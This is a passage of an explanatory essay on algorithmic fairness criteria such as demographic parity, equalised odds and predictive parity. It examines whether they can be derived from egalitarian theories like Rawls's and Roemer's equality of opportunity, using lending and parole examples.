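Binns also argued that if past injustice explains why two groups have different base rates, that history bears on how to respond when the criteria conflict, although he conceded that it doesn't directly settle which criterion to use. He thought some complaints are about how people are represented rather than how benefits are distributed. For example, researchers have found gender stereotypes in word embeddings, which are numerical representations of words that software learns from large bodies of text. The objection to how the software represents women applies even if nobody loses a job or a loan.

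Binns listed egalitarian questions to ask about a system, but warned that the available data would often be too limited to answer them. *Egalitarian Machine Learning* (2023) adopts his placeholder reading and looks for the egalitarian roots of particular criteria. In *On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness*, Binns (2019) used accounts of egalitarian fairness to argue that group and individual criteria do not fundamentally conflict.

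### Why the connection was attractive

The timing of the egalitarian label owes much to the COMPAS dispute. Until 2016, a researcher could propose a criterion without rejecting anyone else's, but proofs by Kleinberg and colleagues and by Chouldechova then showed that adopting one usually meant giving up another. Hertweck and colleagues say that this made a philosophical understanding of the criteria more urgent.

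Distributive justice seemed relevant because lending and bail systems hand out benefits and burdens, and theories of distributive justice concern how to share them. Each criterion also requires some statistic to be equal across groups, so it resembles a demand for equality. Kuppler and colleagues note that all the main contemporary theories of distributive justice begin from the moral equality of human beings, including theories that permit very unequal shares. Most of these theories are compatible with a requirement to treat groups alike in some respect, so the resemblance is weak evidence that the criteria are egalitarian.

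### Leben's competing principles

Leben (2020), in *Normative Principles for Evaluating Fairness in Machine Learning*, began from the incompatibility proofs and followed Binns in looking to political philosophy for a way to choose among the criteria. He treated rates of success and error as things to distribute, and asked what distribution different moral principles would require.

His example is a tool that rates 600 white and 200 black prisoners before parole decisions. It rates half of each group high-risk, and in each group 90% of the prisoners with that rating reoffend. It therefore satisfies demographic parity and predictive parity. But it rates as high-risk 17% of the black prisoners who don't reoffend, compared with 10% of the white ones. It also identifies 93% of the white prisoners who do reoffend, but only 64% of the black ones.

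One of the two egalitarian responses Leben described is an intent-based view, which holds designers responsible for the classification they aim at and treats unequal error rates as foreseen side effects. He associated this view with demographic parity and predictive parity, and attributed it to Northpointe in its defence of COMPAS. This history is partly wrong, because COMPAS came close to predictive parity but was far from demographic parity. In ProPublica's figures, it rated about 59% of black defendants and just over a third of white defendants medium or high risk.

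On a compensation-based view, fairness depends on whom the system makes worse off than before. Leben took the details from Aequitas, a toolkit for auditing algorithms. For systems that punish people, Aequitas compares false positive rates, because a false positive harms someone who should have escaped punishment. For systems that assist people, it compares false negative rates, which measure how often people who should have received help did not. Leben objected that this view allows any amount of inequality in mistakes that benefit people, such as rating dangerous prisoners as safe.

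Leben's desert principle rewards people in proportion to their work and minimises the effects of luck. One way to apply it is to require equal rates of favourable decisions among people who are alike in legitimate respects. A parole tool might use prior convictions but not parents' education, no matter how well parents' education predicts reoffending. If the only legitimate respect is whether someone actually has the predicted outcome, the result is equal true positive rates. Leben says in a footnote that luck egalitarianism and desert look identical for his purposes. Both therefore face the difficulty of separating effort from luck.

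Leben also derived a test from libertarianism, treating each group's base rate as its "contribution". Under this test, a classifier is unfair only if it enlarges the existing inequality. The base rates in his example are 48% for white prisoners and 70% for black prisoners, a gap of 22 percentage points. The 7-point gap in false positive rates therefore passes, but the 29-point gap in false negative rates fails. Leben's formula compares proportions instead of gaps, and by that measure the tool fails on both. It is hard to see why a libertarian would regard a group's rate of reoffending as an investment that entitles its members to anything, so the result depends mostly on how Leben turned the theory into a formula.

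Finally, consequentialists care about the criteria only as a means to good results. Leben assigned a value to each kind of outcome. For example, releasing a dangerous prisoner counts as 400 units of harm to the public, and needlessly detaining a peaceful prisoner counts as 200 units of harm to the prisoner and their family. A utilitarian would choose the tool with the best total value. The rule Leben calls prioritarian is what others call maximin.

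Lee, Floridi and Singh (2020), in *Formalising trade-offs beyond algorithmic fairness*, also turned to ethics and welfare economics. According to Kuppler and colleagues, the paper links demographic parity to egalitarianism, and equalised odds and each of its two halves to equality of opportunity. These links were incidental to its main proposal, that organisations use a wider set of "Key Ethics Indicators", covering welfare and autonomy as well as fairness, to check whether an algorithm matches the values of the people using it.

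### How later papers passed the labels on

The most influential labels come from *A Moral Framework for Understanding of Fair ML* (Heidari, Gummadi and colleagues, 2018), which shows that several criteria follow from economic definitions of equality of opportunity under stated assumptions about what people deserve. It labels demographic parity and equalised odds Rawlsian, and predictive value parity luck egalitarian. Predictive value parity requires predictive parity among refused applicants as well as approved ones. At least three later papers repeat, extend or report these labels, and each introduces a mistake.

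*It's Not Fairness, and It's Not Fair* (Fish and Stark, 2022) reverses two of these labels. It credits Heidari and colleagues with the view that predictive value parity is Rawlsian and equalised odds luck egalitarian, when they hold the opposite. Their Rawlsian definition requires that what a person deserves not depend on the system under evaluation, whereas their luck egalitarian definition allows it to. Predictive value parity does not fit the Rawlsian definition because it uses the prediction itself as the measure of desert, and the prediction depends on the system. The reversal does not affect Fish and Stark's objection that all such criteria overlook unequal social relations.

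Kuppler and colleagues say they agree with Heidari and colleagues that demographic parity is luck egalitarian. The 2018 version of Heidari and colleagues' paper calls it Rawlsian, though Kuppler and colleagues cite the version published in 2019. The choice of label hardly matters here. The Rawlsian definition compares people who have made the same effort, and the luck egalitarian one compares people who rank equally for effort within their own group. Heidari and colleagues obtain demographic parity by assuming that everyone is equally deserving. There are then no differences in effort to rank, so both definitions require the same thing.

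Carey and Wu (2022), in *The Fairness Field Guide*, turn the labels into a reference table, with a column that marks each criterion "Rawls'" or "LE". They extend the scheme to calibration, which they mark luck egalitarian, and to several criteria that Heidari and colleagues did not discuss. Some details go wrong on the way:

- Heidari and colleagues subtract what a person should receive from what the person actually receives. Carey and Wu describe these quantities as "circumstance" and "actual effort". The first is almost the reverse of the original meaning, since the quantity is supposed to exclude the effects of circumstance.
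- In their proof for demographic parity, they write the assumption that everyone is equally deserving as though everyone had a favourable true outcome. Taken literally, this limits the comparison to people who would repay and yields equal true positive rates. They reach demographic parity only by dropping the restriction partway through.
- They call "treatment equality", an equal ratio of false negatives to false positives, Rawlsian because it combines two error rates that they have already labelled Rawlsian. But the earlier bank, once repaired to satisfy equalised odds, makes two false negatives for every false positive in group A and only about 0.9 in group B. A system can satisfy one criterion and fail the other, so the label does not carry over.

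The table below sets out the main attributions. A dash means that the work, or Kuppler and colleagues' account of it, gives no match.

| Source | Demographic parity | Equalised odds or its parts | Predictive parity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gajane and Pechenizkiy, as Kuppler and colleagues report | Egalitarianism | Equality of opportunity (equal true positive rates) | — |
| Binns | Equality of outcome | Equality of opportunity (equal true positive rates) | — |
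| Heidari and colleagues | Rawlsian | Rawlsian | Luck egalitarian |
| Leben | Intent-based egalitarianism | Compensation (error rates); desert (equal true positive rates) | Intent-based egalitarianism |
| Lee and colleagues, as Kuppler and colleagues report | Egalitarianism | Equality of opportunity | — |
| Kuppler and colleagues | Luck egalitarianism | Equality of opportunity | Equality of opportunity |
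| Fish and Stark, reporting Heidari and colleagues | — | Luck egalitarian | Rawlsian |
| Carey and Wu | Rawlsian | Rawlsian | Luck egalitarian |

### Why the labels disagree

Some of the disagreement is about words. "Equality of outcome" and "egalitarianism" probably mean much the same thing when applied to demographic parity. Kuppler and colleagues avoid "egalitarianism" because strict egalitarianism compares all individuals, while demographic parity compares only selected groups. "Equality of opportunity" is more ambiguous, since it may refer to Rawls's principle, to a family of theories that includes luck egalitarianism, or to the criterion that Hardt and colleagues named.

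A larger part of the disagreement comes from different assumptions about merit and benefit. Demographic parity looks luck egalitarian only if group membership is taken to represent bad luck, as it is by Kuppler and colleagues. Equalised odds looks Rawlsian only if borrowers are considered accountable for repayment. Writers have to supply these assumptions about borrowers and their circumstances, because the formulas don't contain them.

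The criteria alone are not enough to identify a theory of justice. In Leben's scheme, for example, a bank loan is a form of assistance, so his compensation-based view requires equal false negative rates among people who would repay. Elsewhere, he derives equal true positive rates from desert. These are the same criterion, because the false negative rate is one minus the true positive rate.

A single theory can also lead to different criteria. Suppose two luck egalitarians are judging the bank. One thinks that people repay or default mainly because of their own choices, and so wants the bank to treat people with the same outcome alike, as equalised odds requires. The other thinks that defaults mostly result from being born poor. She therefore thinks those who repay are no more deserving than those who default, and could favour demographic parity. They disagree only about why people default,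 which the bank's table of outcomes and decisions does not record.

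## Can the criteria be derived from equality of opportunity?

Hertweck, Heitz and Loi (2020) observe that researchers usually defend a fairness criterion by its mathematical properties and rarely explain its moral assumptions. Heidari and colleagues tried to supply those assumptions. They started from John Roemer's theory and treated what people deserve and what benefits them as variables in a definition of equal opportunity.

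### Circumstance, effort and policy

In Roemer's model, how a person fares depends on circumstances, effort and policy. Circumstances are the factors for which society does not hold the person responsible, such as their parents' class, and effort is the actions for which it does. Policy is whatever the government controls. *Equality of opportunity* (Roemer, 2002) gives the example of earning power, with years of schooling as effort and spending per pupil as policy. Opportunities are equal when people who made the same effort do equally well whatever their circumstances. Roemer sees nothing wrong with one person earning more than another because of greater effort.

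Circumstances also shape effort. Children at bad schools, for example, tend to leave earlier, and they did not choose the school. Roemer therefore groups people with the same circumstances into a "type" and measures effort by a person's rank within their type. Suppose effort is spread evenly from 1 to 2 in an advantaged type and from 0.25 to 1.25 in a disadvantaged one. An effort of 1.25 is the highest in the disadvantaged type, but three-quarters of people in the advantaged type exceed it. Roemer would say that a disadvantaged person with this effort tried very hard and an advantaged person with the same effort did not.

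Write v for the outcome of a person at rank π in type t under policy φ. Ideally v would be the same for every type at each rank. Policies can rarely achieve that, so Roemer usually looks for the policy that maximises

$$\int_0^1 \min_t v^t(\pi,\varphi)\, d\pi$$

The formula counts only the type that does worst at each rank, then averages over the ranks. It is maximin between types but utilitarian between ranks, and it gives no priority to people who made little effort.

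Researchers seldom observe effort directly, so Roemer infers it from results, assuming that within a type, whoever does better tried harder. He concedes that this counts luck and any omitted circumstances as effort. Roemer (2024), in *Epistemological Issues in the Theory of Equality of Opportunity*, recommends including as many circumstances as the data allow, and gives an example with 128 types. Philosophers have invented cases in which a hidden circumstance is mistaken for laziness. Roemer replies that social science aims only to be approximately right about whole populations.

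David Jenkins objects that the model assumes one can compare effort between people in radically unequal circumstances. More data would not remove this objection. Roemer's Jack, a white man from an advantaged background, and Jill, a black woman from a disadvantaged one, count as having tried equally hard if each is at the 60th percentile of their type, even if Jack studied for many more hours. Their ranks show how each did among similar people. Treating equal ranks as equal effort requires a further assumption, which Roemer himself says is sensible only with a causal theory of why studying was harder for Jill.

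### Two definitions of equal opportunity

Heidari and colleagues treat a predictive model as the policy, and race, sex and other morally irrelevant features as circumstances. They then distinguish two kinds of utility. Actual utility, A, is what a person gets once the model has made its prediction. Effort-based utility, D, is what the person should get, considering only the things they are accountable for. The difference is the person's advantage:

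$$U = A - D$$

An imperfect model gives some people more than they should get and others less, and U measures the gain or loss. D no longer stands for the bank's decision here. Heidari and colleagues write Ŷ for the prediction and treat it as the decision.

Their Rawlsian definition compares people with the same D. Among them, advantage must have the same distribution in every group:

$$P(U \leq u \mid G=g, D=d) = P(U \leq u \mid G=g', D=d)$$

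What a person deserves must not depend on their circumstances or on the model. The formula comes from earlier work in economics and is more general than Rawls's own principle, which covers only competition for social positions.

The luck egalitarian definition follows Roemer. It replaces the level of D with a person's rank π in their own group's distribution of D:

$$P(U \leq u \mid G=g, \Pi=\pi) = P(U \leq u \mid G=g', \Pi=\pi)$$

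D may now depend on the model, because ranking is supposed to filter out whatever affects a whole group.

Four job applicants illustrate the difference. Their years of education count as effort and their gender as circumstance. Alice and Bob each have five years of education, Anna has three and Ben has seven. Under the Rawlsian definition, Alice and Bob should have the same prospects. Under the luck egalitarian definition, Alice should have the same prospects as Ben, because each is the more educated of the two applicants of their gender. Bob may then get a worse job than Alice, even though they are equally educated. Roemer also counted years of schooling as effort in 2002, but by 2024 he held that children below an age of consent, perhaps 16, are not responsible for anything they do. On that view, much of the applicants' education would be circumstance.

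### From the definitions to the criteria

To reach equalised odds, Heidari and colleagues assume that the favourable decision is the benefit (A = Ŷ) and that the true outcome fixes what each person should get (D = Y). In lending, this means that people who would repay should get a loan and people who would default should not. Advantage (U) is then Ŷ − Y, which is 0 for a correct decision, −1 for a refused repayer and +1 for an approved defaulter. The Rawlsian definition requires U to have the same distribution in both groups among people with the same D. The bank must therefore refuse the same share of repayers in each group, which gives equal true positive rates, and approve the same share of defaulters, which gives equal false positive rates. The bank in the earlier example fails because it refuses 20% of repayers in group A and 40% in group B.

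Demographic parity follows if the decision is still the benefit but everyone has the same D, say 1. Advantage is then 0 for anyone the bank approves and −1 for anyone it refuses. Because D is the same for everyone, the definition compares entire groups, so their approval rates must be equal.

Heidari and colleagues' example for demographic parity does not fit this proof. They describe an invasive medical examination that benefits patients who have a disease and harms those who don't, and they assume that all patients deserve the best result. The benefit in this example is getting the right decision, but in the proof it is getting the favourable one. A perfect test would give every patient the best result, but it would violate demographic parity if the disease were more common in one group. If the benefit is defined as getting the right decision and D is constant, the Rawlsian definition requires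 equal accuracy.

Heidari and colleagues swap the variables to derive predictive value parity, which applies predictive parity to refused applicants as well as approved ones. The true outcome is now the benefit (A = Y), and the prediction determines what people should get (D = Ŷ). Since D depends on the model, they need the luck egalitarian definition. They infer that D has only two ranks because a yes-or-no prediction takes only two values, so they compare people with the same prediction. Advantage is Y − Ŷ, which for an approved applicant is 0 after repaying and −1 after defaulting. These values have the same distribution in both groups only if approved applicants in each group repay equally often. The same argument applies to refused applicants.

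| Criterion | Actual utility A | Effort-based utility D | Definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equalised odds | Decision | True outcome | Rawlsian |
| Demographic parity | Decision | Same for everyone | Rawlsian |
| Equal accuracy | Squared error of the prediction | Zero for everyone | Rawlsian |
| Predictive value parity | True outcome | Prediction | Luck egalitarian |

The idea that a prediction determines what someone deserves is odd, but Heidari and colleagues support it with two examples. The first is that the law punishes equally risky drunk drivers alike, although only some of them crash and which ones do is a matter of luck. The second, more detailed example is an online course with a difficult oral exam. Students who fail must wait a year to retake it, so software predicts from their study habits whether they will pass. Passing is the benefit, and the students are arguably responsible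 for their chances because the prediction reflects how they studied. A prediction that a student will pass should then be equally reliable for black and Asian students. On this view, however, replacing the software would change what some students deserve even if they had studied in the same way.

The derivation also suggests a new way to interpret the proofs that the criteria conflict. Equalised odds assumes that people are accountable for their true outcomes, while predictive value parity assumes that they are accountable for the predictions made about them. Heidari and colleagues argue that usually at most one of these assumptions is acceptable in a given context, so there is often no moral reason to want both criteria. This removes the dilemma for anyone who is sure which assumption holds. But someone who thinks that borrowers are partly responsible for defaulting and partly victims of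 circumstance accepts neither assumption, so the table gives them no criterion.

### The experiment on crime predictions

Heidari and colleagues also proposed their own measure, the average utility of the worst-off group. Roemer lists a version of it as an alternative to his usual rule. This version takes the minimum across groups after averaging over effort ranks instead of before. Averaging over all the ranks in a group gives the group's mean, so the measure doesn't compare people of equal effort.

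They tried the measure on a public dataset of 1,994 American communities, each described by 101 features, and used linear regression to predict violent crime per head. They rescaled crime so that scores ran from 0 to 1, with higher scores meaning less crime. A community belonged to the protected group if more than half its residents were African American, Hispanic or Asian. For a true score y and a predicted score ŷ, they invented these utilities for the purpose of illustration:

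$$u_{\text{majority-white}} = 1 + 0.5\hat{y}y - 0.5\hat{y}$$

$$u_{\text{minority}} = 1 + 3\hat{y}y + 2\hat{y} - y$$

Heidari and colleagues compared their own model, which maximised the mean utility of the worse-off group, with one using an earlier fairness method that pushes predictions above the true scores on average. Both models had a limit on prediction error. The researchers varied this limit and used five-fold cross-validation to measure how far the groups differed in overprediction and underprediction, the regression counterparts of false positive and false negative rates. They plotted the results as curves, without numerical values. In the comparison model, the differences between groups soon fell to zero, but the worse-off group had very low utility. In their own model, both the differences and utility rose as they allowed more error. They concluded that the wrong fairness measure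 can have "devastating" consequences for the disadvantaged group.

Much of this result comes from the invented formulas. A more favourable prediction helps a minority community but generally hurts a majority-white one. When the true score is 0.6, raising the prediction from 0.6 to 0.8 increases a minority community's utility from 2.68 to 3.44 and reduces a majority-white community's from 0.88 to 0.84. With perfect predictions, every majority-white community would have a utility of at most 1 and every minority community at least 1. Heidari and colleagues counted whichever group had the lower mean as disadvantaged, so the group harmed by the comparison model was probably the majority-white communities. The experiment illustrates that equalising errors can lower the welfare of the worst-off group, but it gives no reason to think that a fairness criterion would harm minority communities in practice.

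### Do the assumptions do all the work?

In the Rawlsian proofs, subtracting D makes no difference. The definition compares people with the same D, so the subtraction changes A by the same amount for each of them. Among these people, U has the same distribution in every group exactly when A does, so the definition requires only that A have the same distribution in every group.

Any criterion that compares one quantity between groups, among people who are alike in some other respect, has this form and can be derived by calling the quantity A and the respect D. The entry for equal accuracy shows how little the method rules out, because it treats being misjudged as the benefit, whether the mistake helps or harms. Heidari and colleagues themselves criticise the criterion for this reason. If D were height, one could use the same proof to derive a rule that equally tall people of every race must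 get loans at the same rate.

D may not depend on group or model, which rules out some of these choices. But the formal version lets D depend on the true outcome Y, and a poor start in life can affect whether someone repays. Heidari and colleagues warn that true outcomes may be "tainted by past injustices" and that users must check the assumption in each case.

That check is hardest to pass when the groups have different base rates, which is also when a theory is needed to choose between the criteria. In the bank example, 60% of group A and 40% of group B would repay. If D = Y, members of group A deserve loans more often, and a defender has to explain how the groups came to differ in something that circumstances are not supposed to affect. If the base rates were equal, there would be nothing to explain, but the criteria would not conflict either.

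Economists also dispute how much effort should earn. In *Equal Opportunity, Reward and Respect for Preferences*, a reply to Roemer, Fleurbaey (2012) distinguishes the principle of compensating people for their circumstances from the principle that governs rewards. D is the utility that a person's effort merits, so using it assumes that the rewards are already settled. The amounts cancel in the Rawlsian definition, which depends only on which people share the same D, but they remain in the measure based on the worst-off group. That measure therefore requires an answer to the dispute.

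Heidari and colleagues say they do not advocate any particular criterion, and they leave the choice of D to stakeholders and experts in each field. Once people have decided what borrowers are accountable for and what benefits them, they can use the derivation to work out which rates to compare. But the derivation does not make the criteria egalitarian, because someone who cares only about rewarding creditworthiness could also set D equal to Y. The proofs therefore do not support Carey and Wu's claim that Rawls's equality of opportunity is a foundation for many of the proposed criteria.

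### Rank and prediction come apart

The luck egalitarian proof has a separate fault in the step from ranks to predictions. The bank approves 60 of 100 applicants in group A and 30 of 100 in group B. If D is the prediction, approved applicants rank above refused ones in each group, so refused applicants fill the bottom 40% of group A and the bottom 70% of group B. The median applicant is therefore approved in group A and refused in group B. Roemer's method would compare these two people, but the proof compares approved applicants in one group with approved applicants in the other.

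The proof compares people with the same absolute level of D, as the Rawlsian definition does, but it uses a D that the Rawlsian definition rules out. People with the same prediction have the same rank only when the groups have equal approval rates, as demographic parity requires.

Applied as written, the luck egalitarian definition requires far more than predictive value parity. Suppose that applicants with the same prediction are spread evenly over the ranks they share. Between the 40th and 70th percentiles, applicants in group A are approved, so their advantage is 0 or −1, while applicants in group B are refused, so theirs is 0 or 1. The two distributions can match only if everyone's advantage is 0, meaning that all these approved applicants repay and all these refused applicants would default. Comparisons at higher and lower ranks extend this to everyone else, so the bank must predict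 perfectly. If approval rates were equal, the definition would not require perfect prediction. It would yield predictive value parity, but only alongside demographic parity, and a bank can satisfy both only if the groups' base rates are equal.

A finer score does not help, because calibration also compares people with the same score rather than the same rank. So the proof doesn't support Carey and Wu's description of calibration as luck egalitarian either.

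If the loan itself is the good, however, Roemer's method requires applicants at the same rank to have the same chance of a loan in each group. Each rank contains the same share of every group, so overall approval rates must also be equal, whatever counts as effort. The bank could comply by approving the 45 applicants with the highest scores in each group. Demographic parity therefore has a better claim than predictive parity to follow from Roemer's model. But it is weaker than what the model requires, because a bank could also satisfy demographic parity by approving the top 45 applicants in one group and 45 chosen at random in the other.

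### Fair equality of chances

Loi and Heidari later worked with the philosopher Anders Herlitz to develop a principle that doesn't use ranks. They posted a first version, *Fair Equality of Chances for Prediction-based Decisions*, in 2019, and *Economics and Philosophy* published the article in 2023. In the published version, they distinguish just outcomes from fair procedures. An outcome is just if people get what they should under some theory of justice, whether that theory is based on need, responsibility or desert. Trials and predictions are imperfect procedures because they are meant to produce just outcomes but sometimes fail. They can still be fair if these failures don't systematically favour one social group.

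The principle uses J, the "justifier", for whatever feature makes unequal outcomes just. U is now the benefit or harm itself, with nothing subtracted. People with the same J must have the same expected U in every group:

$$E(U \mid G=g, J=j) = E(U \mid G=g', J=j)$$

The groups must be socially salient, meaning that being seen as a member matters in many areas of social life. Groups defined by race or sex usually qualify, while people born on odd-numbered days do not. A procedure that breaks the rule is unfair, but one that satisfies it may still be unfair for some other reason.

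Equalised odds follows if the decision is the benefit and the true outcome is the justifier. Loi and colleagues imagine a city that gives cash to keep children in school, on the view that all and only those who would otherwise leave early should get it. Children who would leave must then have the same chance of getting the money whatever their race, and so must children who would stay. If black children are more likely to leave school early, the black children the city refuses will be at greater risk, on average, than the white children it refuses. Loi and colleagues accept this seemingly strange result because any choice between the criteria has some counterintuitive consequence.

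Predictive value parity follows if the true outcome is the benefit and the decision is the justifier. Loi and colleagues give the example of a company that lets amateurs drive Formula 1 cars and advises the riskier ones not to race. They suppose that clients advised to race deserve to survive, and that clients who ignore a warning have no comparable claim. Clients who received the same advice should then be equally likely to survive, whatever their group. Loi and colleagues admit that they picked this theory of justice to fit the criterion. The theory also lets the company's advice determine who deserves to survive, even when the advice is worthless. If men and women crashed equally often, the company could satisfy the criterion by issuing warnings at random. A footnote gives a more convincing example from insurance, where people who pay the same premium should have the same expected claims.

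Loi and colleagues call cases where fairness requires either criterion "highly special" and accept that they may rarely occur, but regard even that as a useful finding. Baumann and Heitz (*Group Fairness in Prediction-Based Decision Making*, 2022) build the principle into a step-by-step procedure for choosing a criterion, and Baumann, Hertweck and colleagues (2023) propose a more general framework. Hinsch (*Framing Computational Fairness and Non-Discrimination*, 2026) also separates procedural fairness from distributive justice, but argues that a single formal criterion settles the procedural question.

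Loi and colleagues defend the comparison between groups mainly by appeal to intuition. If courts convicted 30% of innocent black men and 20% of innocent white men, most people would think it unfair, and might still think so after learning that race was not the cause. The philosopher Fabian Beigang tests this intuition with a case in which a system marks young students' papers less accurately, and one religious group happens to have more young students. Beigang argues that the system is biased by age, not religion. Loi and colleagues reply that it is also unfair to the religious group, provided the link between age and religion is a lasting feature of the society.

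The philosopher John Broome holds that people with equally strong claims to something that cannot be shared should each have the same chance of getting it, as in a lottery. Sune Holm has used this idea to justify criteria such as equalised odds. Castro and Loi, in *The Fair Chances in Algorithmic Fairness*, object that Broome's principle concerns each individual's chance, which the criteria do not equalise. Even if 80% of repayers in both groups got loans, a bank with a fixed threshold would be certain to approve some repayers and certain to refuse the rest. Loi and colleagues therefore compare the prospects of a generic member of each group.

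### Equal chances for every group

Cangiotti and Loi (2022), in *Group Fairness Is Not Derivable From Justice*, considered the effect of no longer restricting fairness criteria to socially salient groups. A theory of justice specifies which features justify unequal outcomes. In a criminal trial, only guilt is relevant, so a defendant's birthday is as irrelevant as their sex. A rule derived from the theory alone would therefore have to give all innocent people the same chance of acquittal, and all guilty people the same chance of conviction, whatever their other traits.

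Cangiotti and Loi prove that hardly any procedure can do this. Their argument has four steps:

1. In a deterministic procedure, some set of facts settles the verdict, and the same facts always lead to the same verdict. The facts may include the evidence, the defendant's tone of voice and whether the judge is hungry. Write X = 1 if they lead to acquittal and X = 0 if they lead to conviction.
2. Unless the procedure is perfect, X does not match innocence exactly. Some innocent people look guilty, or some guilty people look innocent.
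3. Suppose that some innocent people look guilty and others do not. Those with X = 1 are certain of acquittal, and those with X = 0 are certain of conviction.
4. These two sets of people are equally innocent and differ only in a trait that is not innocence. Their chances are unequal, so the procedure is unfair to one of them.

The same argument applies to guilty defendants. A court that never convicted the innocent but let some of the guilty go would be fair to the innocent but unfair among the guilty. The only procedures the argument doesn't apply to are perfect ones, ones that convict everybody or acquit everybody, and lotteries such as a coin toss, where no earlier fact determines the verdict.

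Adding a little randomness does not give everyone who would repay an equal chance of a loan. When the bank withdrew one in six of group A's approvals at random to achieve equalised odds, a repayer it had first approved kept a five-in-six chance of the loan, while one it had first refused had none. A random procedure can give equal chances across every trait only if it ignores the evidence or responds directly to guilt or repayment, which would require already knowing who is guilty or who will repay.

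Fairness between a few chosen groups remains possible. Cangiotti and Loi imagine 6,000 male defendants, of whom 2,000 are guilty, and 4,000 female defendants, of whom 500 are guilty. A court that convicts 75% of the guilty and 10% of the innocent treats men and women equally in their sense. It convicts 1,500 guilty and 400 innocent men, and 375 guilty and 350 innocent women. Nearly half the convicted women are innocent, compared with about a fifth of the convicted men. So convictions may be much less reliable for one group even where equal chances are achievable.

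One can object that X is not morally arbitrary, because good evidence tracks innocence. Cangiotti and Loi answer that sex might also correlate with innocence, and most people would still think it unfair to convict on that basis. This shows that correlation alone does not make a trait an acceptable basis for conviction, but not that a fingerprint is as arbitrary as sex, since a fingerprint bears on what this defendant did. A theory of fairness must still explain what separates the two, and one that only requires courts to convict the guilty does not.

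Limiting the comparison to socially salient groups, as fair equality of chances does, blocks the proof, because people who look guilty on the evidence are not normally a socially salient group. But the limit assumes that inequality between such groups matters, and the theory that supplied J does not include that view. In a summary of their proof, Cangiotti and Loi say they want to encourage a search for a theory that includes it. They also mention the more radical option of giving up group fairness and minimising the number of unjust outcomes.

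The proof exposes an unstated assumption in the derivation by Heidari and colleagues, though it follows almost directly from the definitions and few people would ask a court to treat strong and weak evidence alike. Heidari and colleagues count every feature for which people are not accountable as a circumstance, including postcode and race, and their Rawlsian definition requires equal treatment across all combinations of circumstances. The derivation yields equalised odds between two races only if race is the only circumstance that counts. But class of birth is also a circumstance, and a bank with equal error rates for two races could still refuse most applicants of either race who were born poor and would repay.

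## Do the criteria match what egalitarian theories ask for?

When Rawls wrote about opportunity, his main concern was class of birth. A bank can ignore class and still have equal error rates for two races. Rawls's principle of fair equality of opportunity requires that jobs be open to anyone with the right qualifications, and it also covers the chance to become qualified. In *Fairness as Equality of Opportunity*, Khan, Manis and Stoyanovich sum this up as "Equally talented babies should have equal life prospects".

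### Rawls's principle and a single lender

Rawls ranks fair equality of opportunity below the basic liberties and above the difference principle. A society may not restrict free speech to equalise opportunity, and it may not give talented poor children worse prospects to raise the incomes of the worst off. Khan and colleagues illustrate the first ranking with hiring software that ignores disability but scans social media. If the software can infer a disability from membership of certain groups, applicants have a reason to leave those groups and keep quiet. The employer could then satisfy some fairness criterion while infringing freedoms that Rawls puts first.

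The second ranking provides a test of whether a group criterion applies Rawls's principle. If equal true positive rates applied it, a government would have to secure them before asking which lending rule gave the poorest borrowers the most money. Researchers rarely treat the criteria as that strict. For instance, *On the Moral Justification of Statistical Parity* (Hertweck, Heitz and Loi, 2020) allows a decision-maker to meet demographic parity only in part in order to serve business interests or save lives.

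Rawls also meant his principles for what he called the basic structure, the main institutions of a society, such as its laws, schools and markets. A single lender is a small part of that. Suppose that 100 people from rich families and 100 from poor families apply for loans, and that 60 in each group have the talent and willingness to run a successful business. All 60 from rich families would repay a loan, but only 40 of the 60 from poor families would, because the other 20 went to schools that never taught them to keep accounts. Nobody else would repay. A bank that predicted repayment perfectly would approve 60 applicants from rich families and 40 from poor families. Its true positive rate would be 100% and its false positive rate zero in both groups, so it would satisfy equalised odds. Yet a talented and willing applicant would be certain of a loan if born rich and have about a 67% chance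 if born poor.

A bank can also have unequal error rates in a society that meets Rawls's principle. It may misjudge people from one region because it has had few customers there. If rival lenders know the region well and its schools are good, a talented person born there loses little from the bank's mistakes.

The distinction between a lender and society matters less when nearly every lender uses the same scoring system, because an applicant with a mistaken score then has nowhere else to go. Such a system is arguably part of the basic structure. Even then, Rawls would ask how it affects the life prospects of equally talented people, and its error rates are only one influence on those prospects.

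### Can repayment stand for talent?

Rawls gives a reason to doubt that repayment even roughly measures talent and willingness. He described native endowments as "merely potential", since what people can actually do also depends on encouragement, institutions and fortune. Hertweck and colleagues quote this passage and use it to separate four stages. People are born with some potential, develop it into abilities, leave records from which others estimate those abilities, and receive a decision. Hertweck and colleagues use "life's bias" for whatever makes people with the same potential end up with different abilities, and "measurement bias" for whatever distorts the records. Repayment comes well after life's bias has had its effect, and it also depends on the loan itself, because a very high interest rate makes default more likely.

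Khan and colleagues point out that by the time a system makes its decision, it is too late to give applicants the chance to build qualifications. They say that computer scientists have therefore reinterpreted Rawls to mean that a competition should measure talent and motivation and ignore qualifications that reflect an unequal start. Khan and colleagues list demographic parity and equalised odds as versions of this idea, and say that both assume talent and motivation are equally common in every group. On that assumption, each group should succeed at the same rate.

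But this reasoning supports only demographic parity, which conflicts with equalised odds when base rates differ. The perfect bank in the example approves 60 people from one group and 40 from the other, although the groups are equally talented.

Demographic parity also needs a further assumption. To approve 60 people from poor families, the bank must add 20 who would default. It could satisfy demographic parity by adding either the 20 talented applicants who had poor schooling or 20 applicants with no talent for business, and its records may not distinguish between them. Even if the bank finds the talented 20, a loan could leave them with a default on file, when a bookkeeping course would have helped them more.

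### Formal and substantive opportunity

Khan and colleagues distinguish formal equality of opportunity, under which the best-qualified person wins, from substantive versions, under which people also have a fair chance to become qualified. They count both Rawls's principle and luck egalitarianism as substantive. The philosopher Bernard Williams imagined a society with formal but not substantive equality, in which any child may compete to be a warrior but only warriors' children get enough food and training to win.

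Khan and colleagues call this the "before" problem. Their "after" problem is that winners gain experience that helps them win again. In their example, an investment bank gives its male staff larger portfolios and faster promotions. Years later, a man wins a senior post in a formally fair competition, and his greater experience seems to explain the result. Elizabeth Anderson calls this "discrimination laundering".

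Khan and colleagues do not think that every decision should correct for this history. They put lending near the formal end of a spectrum, because a bank needs customers who will repay, not those who would have repaid in luckier circumstances. They put university admissions nearer the substantive end, because a degree is itself a chance to build qualifications. A law firm might take an intermediate approach by requiring a paralegal certificate and then choosing interviewees by lottery from everyone who has one.

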